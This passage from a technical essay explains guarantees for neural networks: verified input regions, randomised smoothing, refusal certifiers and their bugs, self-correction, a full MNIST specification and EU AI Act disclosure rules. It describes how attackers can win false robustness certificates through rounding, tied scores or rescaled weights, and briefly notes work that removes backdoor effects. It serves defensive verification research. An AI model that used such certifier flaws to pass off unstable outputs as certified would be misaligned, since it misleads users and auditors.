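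The program uses sampling only to choose where to cut, so a bad sample can slow it down but can't put a bad input into a proved region.

In one example, a network has to say which of four parking areas contains a point (x₁, x₂). For the requirement that area 1 scores higher than area 2, the first linear function is

2.98 − 4.12x₁ + x₂.

This is positive at (0.5, 0.5) but about −0.23 at (0.9, 0.5), which is also in area 1, so the second point is still unproved.

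Zhang and colleagues also tested a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. They chose a box of situations in which the other aircraft is lower and descending while the pilot's own aircraft isn't descending, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". The program took 5.62 seconds and six regions to prove that the network gives this advice on at least 90.8% of the box. For the controller of a simulated moon lander, which has eight inputs, the program needed about seven minutes and 120 regions to reach 90%.

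For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the verifier α,β-CROWN reported only that the property was false somewhere in the input box. PREMAP returned two regions that covered about 95% of the inputs for which the property was true.

Computing the exact region is much harder. For the parking network, an exact method took nearly an hour, while PREMAP's approximation took about a second. Clement and colleagues note that the exact problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases.

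The 90.8% is a share of volume and doesn't describe how often pilots get the right advice. The other 9.2% of the box might contain most real encounters. The earlier bound, μ(E) ≤ c · λ(E), sets no limit on that share if encounters are anywhere more than about 11 times as dense as an even spread. A developer who publishes only the percentage leaves out the most useful part of the result, which is the six regions themselves. With those, an airline could check whether each encounter in its flight records was covered, and so estimate the probability that an encounter is covered.

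### Probabilities over the system's own noise

A probability in a guarantee means little unless the reader knows what is random. Conformal prediction averages over inputs, so its guarantee doesn't apply to inputs an attacker picks. In randomised smoothing, the system adds the random noise itself, and the guarantee covers every input.

The system makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. Suppose a class would receive a share p of the votes in the long run, and p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the same class still wins after any change to the input shorter than

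σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat border, and a change of length r towards it lowers Φ⁻¹ of the vote share by r/σ. The class keeps its majority until this value reaches zero.

The system can't measure p exactly, so it computes a lower limit that exceeds the true p with probability at most α. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the usual 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. If 99,000 copies vote for one class, a simple statistical bound subtracts 0.0059 from the share of 0.99, giving a lower limit of 0.9841. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.07. The system abstains if the lower limit is one half or less, as it is with 50,500 votes.

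The error rate α applies to each input separately, provided that the system draws the noise after the input is fixed. If α is 0.001, an attacker can't find an input with a higher chance than that of getting a false certificate, but can keep trying. After a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

Mu and Lim point out that if a guarantee tolerates a small share of bad neighbours, proving it by sampling requires a second probability. Smoothing needs only one, α, because a true certificate allows no bad neighbours within its radius.

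Certification takes extra time and lowers accuracy. In Voráček and Hein's tests, certifying one small colour photograph took about ten seconds, whereas an ordinary classifier runs only once per photograph. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 made larger radii possible but reduced the share of photographs classified correctly from 83.6% to 51.2%. Even when the vote of 100,000 copies is unanimous, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

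### How rounding broke the certificates

Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes exact real numbers. Voráček and Hein found a classifier of one number x for which this matters. It answers 1 if the machine's result for

(x − a) + a

is exactly x, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always answer 1. They chose a = 210/255. If the machine adds noise to a and rounds, the result nearly always passes this test. If it adds noise to 0 instead, only 46% of the results pass. Smoothing therefore certified the answer 1 within a distance of 1.26 of a, although the answer at 0, only 0.82 away, is 0.

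The theorem requires that noisy versions of two similar inputs be hard to tell apart. Rounding can make them easy to tell apart, because it leaves traces of each original number and an image contains thousands of numbers. Voráček and Hein could alter a typical small photograph by at most 2/255 in each value so that a noisy copy of the original had only about a 1 in 5 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the altered version. They used this to build a classifier with certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 test photographs, even though each had an adversarial example within distance 1.

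Their repair rounds every noisy value to a fixed grid before the classifier sees it. Rounding alone isn't enough, because the program that generates the noise also makes rounding errors. So they calculate the probability of each grid value to high precision and use a random 64-bit whole number to select the value. This requires only a source of fair coin tosses. The false radius of 1.26 shrinks to 0.6, which is correct, and the results for ordinary classifiers hardly change.

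The repaired method took 9.87 seconds per photograph when it reused the same noise for all photographs, compared with 9.82 seconds before the repair. With fresh noise for each photograph, it took 31.7 seconds. Reusing noise is harmless for a fixed test set but would be risky in a deployed system, because an attacker who learned the noise could look for inputs on which the method gives a false certificate.

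### Refusing to answer

Leino and colleagues' networks refuse an input through an extra output. Let j be the leading class, and let Lᵢⱼ be a limit on how fast the difference between the scores yᵢ and yⱼ can change. The extra output is the largest value of

yᵢ + ε · Lᵢⱼ

over all other classes i. If this is larger than yⱼ, a change of length ε might reverse the answer, and the network refuses. The check takes a single run of the network.

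Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three errors in the software for this method, one of which involved tied scores. When computing the extra output, the software was supposed to leave only the leading class out of the maximum, but it left out every class whose score equalled the leading one. For example, a network with the scores 0.9x and −0.9x has an L of 1.8. At x = 0 the scores tie and the extra output should be 1.8ε, so the software should refuse to certify the answer. Instead, it left out both classes, computed an extra output of minus infinity and certified the answer at every distance, even though x = 0 is on the border between the classes. An attacker who can read a network's weights can search for such ties, and Tobler and colleagues found them in three image classifiers.

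Another error arose because the software added 10⁻⁹ to a length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with very small weights, this made L too small. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The software then certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and stable at a distance of 1.58, but they found counterexamples within that distance for 8,682 of those images. The third error was ordinary rounding, which turned L into zero for a network with extremely small weights.

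Tobler and colleagues then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks programs against their written specifications. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. It also uses a new method to estimate how much each layer can stretch a vector. The old method approached the true value from below, so stopping early gave an unsafe result. The new one repeatedly replaces the layer's table of weights M with MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. After n rounds, it adds up the squares of all entries, takes the square root of the sum, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result.

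For a layer that copies two numbers unchanged, the true stretch is 1. The estimate falls from 1.414 at the start to 1.044 after three rounds and 1.00008 after twelve. The estimate is never below 1, so stopping early only causes more refusals.

These calculations took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a classifier of small colour photographs. Murray's later certifier takes 19.5 seconds for the photograph classifier, because it uses 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding errors. Once L is known, certifying an answer takes milliseconds.

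Refusal lets the user see which answers the guarantee covers. Its main weakness is that an attacker who can't change an answer may still be able to force a refusal, and stopping can itself be dangerous, as it was for the driverless taxis at dark junctions.

### Removing the exceptions

Sometimes a better formula has no exceptions. The usual rule for adding two points on an elliptic curve draws a line through them, with slope

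(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

This divides by zero if the points coincide or lie one above the other, so programs need separate code for those cases. Edwards curves, which have the equation x² + y² = 1 + dx²y², allow a different rule:

x₃ = (x₁y₂ + y₁x₂) / (1 + dx₁x₂y₁y₂)

y₃ = (y₁y₂ − x₁x₂) / (1 − dx₁x₂y₁y₂).

Bernstein and Lange proved in 2007 that these denominators are never zero if d is not a square in the number system used. Cryptographers call such formulas complete.

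For example, if we work with remainders after division by 5 and let d = 2, which is not the square of any remainder, the curve has eight points: (0, ±1), (±1, 0) and (±2, ±2). For any two of them, x₁x₂y₁y₂ is 0, 1 or −1, so each denominator is 1, 3 or 4, never 0. The same formula adds (2, 2) to itself, giving (1, 0), and to its opposite (−2, 2), giving (0, 1), which acts as zero on this curve.

Complete formulas often need more multiplications than incomplete ones, and they remove exceptions only in the step they replace. They would not have stopped Java from accepting the signature (0, 0), because verification divides by s before it adds any points.

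Self-correction removes exceptions without changing the faulty program. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced it in 1990. Suppose a program P should compute f(x) = cx, again keeping only remainders after division by a prime, and is wrong on 1% of inputs. To find f(x), pick a random r and compute

P(x + r) − P(r).

Taken separately, x + r and r are both uniformly random, so each has a 1% chance of being a bad input. The result is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%, whatever x is. If we repeat this 15 times and take the most common result, the chance of an error is below one in a billion, though this takes 30 runs of P instead of one. Knowing every input on which P fails doesn't help an attacker who can't predict r.

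For a polynomial of degree 2, three random-looking inputs are enough, because

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

The method works for any function whose value at every input can be computed from its values at a few other inputs, each random when taken alone. These functions include low-degree polynomials, matrix multiplication and several functions used in cryptography. Recognising photographs doesn't seem to have this structure, since the sum of two photographs usually isn't a photograph of anything.

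The results for learned models are correspondingly narrow. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 that similar methods can remove the effect of backdoors without finding them. Their proofs require the right answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few dominant frequencies. This is a condition on the task, so a dishonest developer can't break it by tampering with the model. Randomised smoothing also combines answers on random inputs, but the new classifier it produces may give wrong answers, whereas self-correction recovers the right one.

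The methods differ most in what they tell a user about a particular input, and in what remains true when an attacker chooses it:

| Statement of exceptions | Can the user tell whether an input is covered? | Does it hold for chosen inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable condition | Yes | Yes |
| Computed region | Yes, but not from its volume alone | Yes, inside the region |
| Probability over inputs | No | No |
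| Probability over added noise | Yes, from the certificate | Yes, with error rate α per attempt |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes, but attackers can cause refusals |
| Self-correction | Every input is covered | Yes, with a tiny error rate |

### A specification in full

Murray's results for a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits contain everything needed for a complete specification:

- **Domain.** An input is any list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, each a 32-bit floating-point number. This includes every image with 256 brightness levels.
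- **Refusal test.** Let m be the computed lead of the top digit over another digit. The system answers only if m − 0.3L − E₁ − E₂ is positive for all nine other digits, where L limits how fast the exact lead can change and E₁ and E₂ limit the rounding errors. It also refuses if any intermediate number might exceed the range of the format.
- **Arithmetic.** The machine rounds each operation to the nearest 32-bit number and keeps extremely small results instead of replacing them with zero.
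- **Claim.** If the system answers on an image, the network assigns the same digit to every 32-bit input within a Euclidean distance of 0.3.
- **Probability of refusal.** For images from the same source as the MNIST test set, the system refuses about 4.5%. The test set contains 10,000 images, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.1% to 4.9%.

For example, if m is 0.9, L is 2 and the two rounding terms add up to 0.01, the test gives 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.29, and the system answers.

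The condition on arithmetic excludes some common software. Murray did not run the network in TensorFlow because its 32-bit calculations replace extremely small numbers with zero. He gives a version of the theory for arithmetic that does this, but without a machine-checked proof. The machine-checked proof of the main theory covers only one order of addition, although the error bound holds for every order.

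The claim contains no probability, so it still holds if an attacker knows the weights and chooses the image. If the attacker changes an image by at most 0.3 and the system answers on both versions, it gives the same digit. Any two images that receive different digits must be almost 0.6 apart. Otherwise some input near the midpoint would lie within 0.3 of both, and the network would have to give it two different digits.

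The claim even holds for the altered networks that had misled the earlier certifier, because the rounding terms depend on the weights.

An attacker can still cause refusals, but not on images that pass a stricter test. If an image's lead is more than 0.6L, then, ignoring rounding, it stays above 0.3L after any change of length 0.3, so the changed image still passes the ordinary test. A developer could report separately how many images pass the stricter test.

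The claim also concerns stability, not correctness. Murray's percentages imply the following counts for the test set:

| | Right digit | Wrong digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 9,517 | 33 | 9,550 |
| System refuses | 323 | 127 | 450 |
| Total | 9,840 | 160 | 10,000 |

The refusal test removes most of the network's errors, along with 323 correct answers. But an attacker could submit one of the 33 images with a stable wrong answer, or a picture that isn't a digit. The error rate of 33 in 9,550, like the probability of refusal, therefore applies only to one source of images.

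### Exceptions that nobody can describe

Someone might object that this works for digits but that nobody can write down the useful exceptions for photographs or language. No formula describes "too blurry to recognise", and nobody can list the ambiguous questions that a language model might misread.

The refusal test partly addresses this because it defines the exceptions by the network's own scores, so nobody has to define blurriness. Some of a geometry prover's conditions have no geometric meaning either, but they still specify exactly which figures the proof covers.

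However, an exact description can exclude so many inputs that the system is of little use. Even with the extra 64-bit measurements, Murray's certifier refuses two thirds of the small colour photographs, and the system answers correctly on only 27.5% of the full set. Many of these refusals may be unnecessary, because Brau and colleagues explain that a network can be stable at an input even when nobody can prove it.

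The property itself is also hard to state for language. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change that can reverse the right answer, and a paraphrase may change every word without changing the right answer. A guarantee that small changes never change a model's answer would therefore be undesirable even if someone could prove it.

Putting the condition on the output instead can help. If a language model writes a proof in Lean, the kernel can reject every invalid proof. The user then has a guarantee about each accepted proof without knowing which problems the model fails on, though someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Similar checks exist for some properties of computer code. Broader properties, such as giving harmless advice, have no exact test. For these the objection is correct, and a developer can honestly give only a failure rate, with the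 source of the test inputs and a warning that the rate does not apply to inputs chosen by attackers.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and what kind of input data it needs.

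This covers part of the digit specification. A provider would have to report the accuracy figures, and a change in the source of the images or in the arithmetic could count as a circumstance that affects them. But Article 13 doesn't require an exact exception set, a proof or a test that users can apply to a single input. A sentence such as "accuracy may be lower in poor light" might satisfy it, though a user couldn't work out from that sentence whether a particular photograph is too dark.

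Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 13 applies from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates depend on the outcome of that proposal, so providers should check the current consolidated text of the Act.
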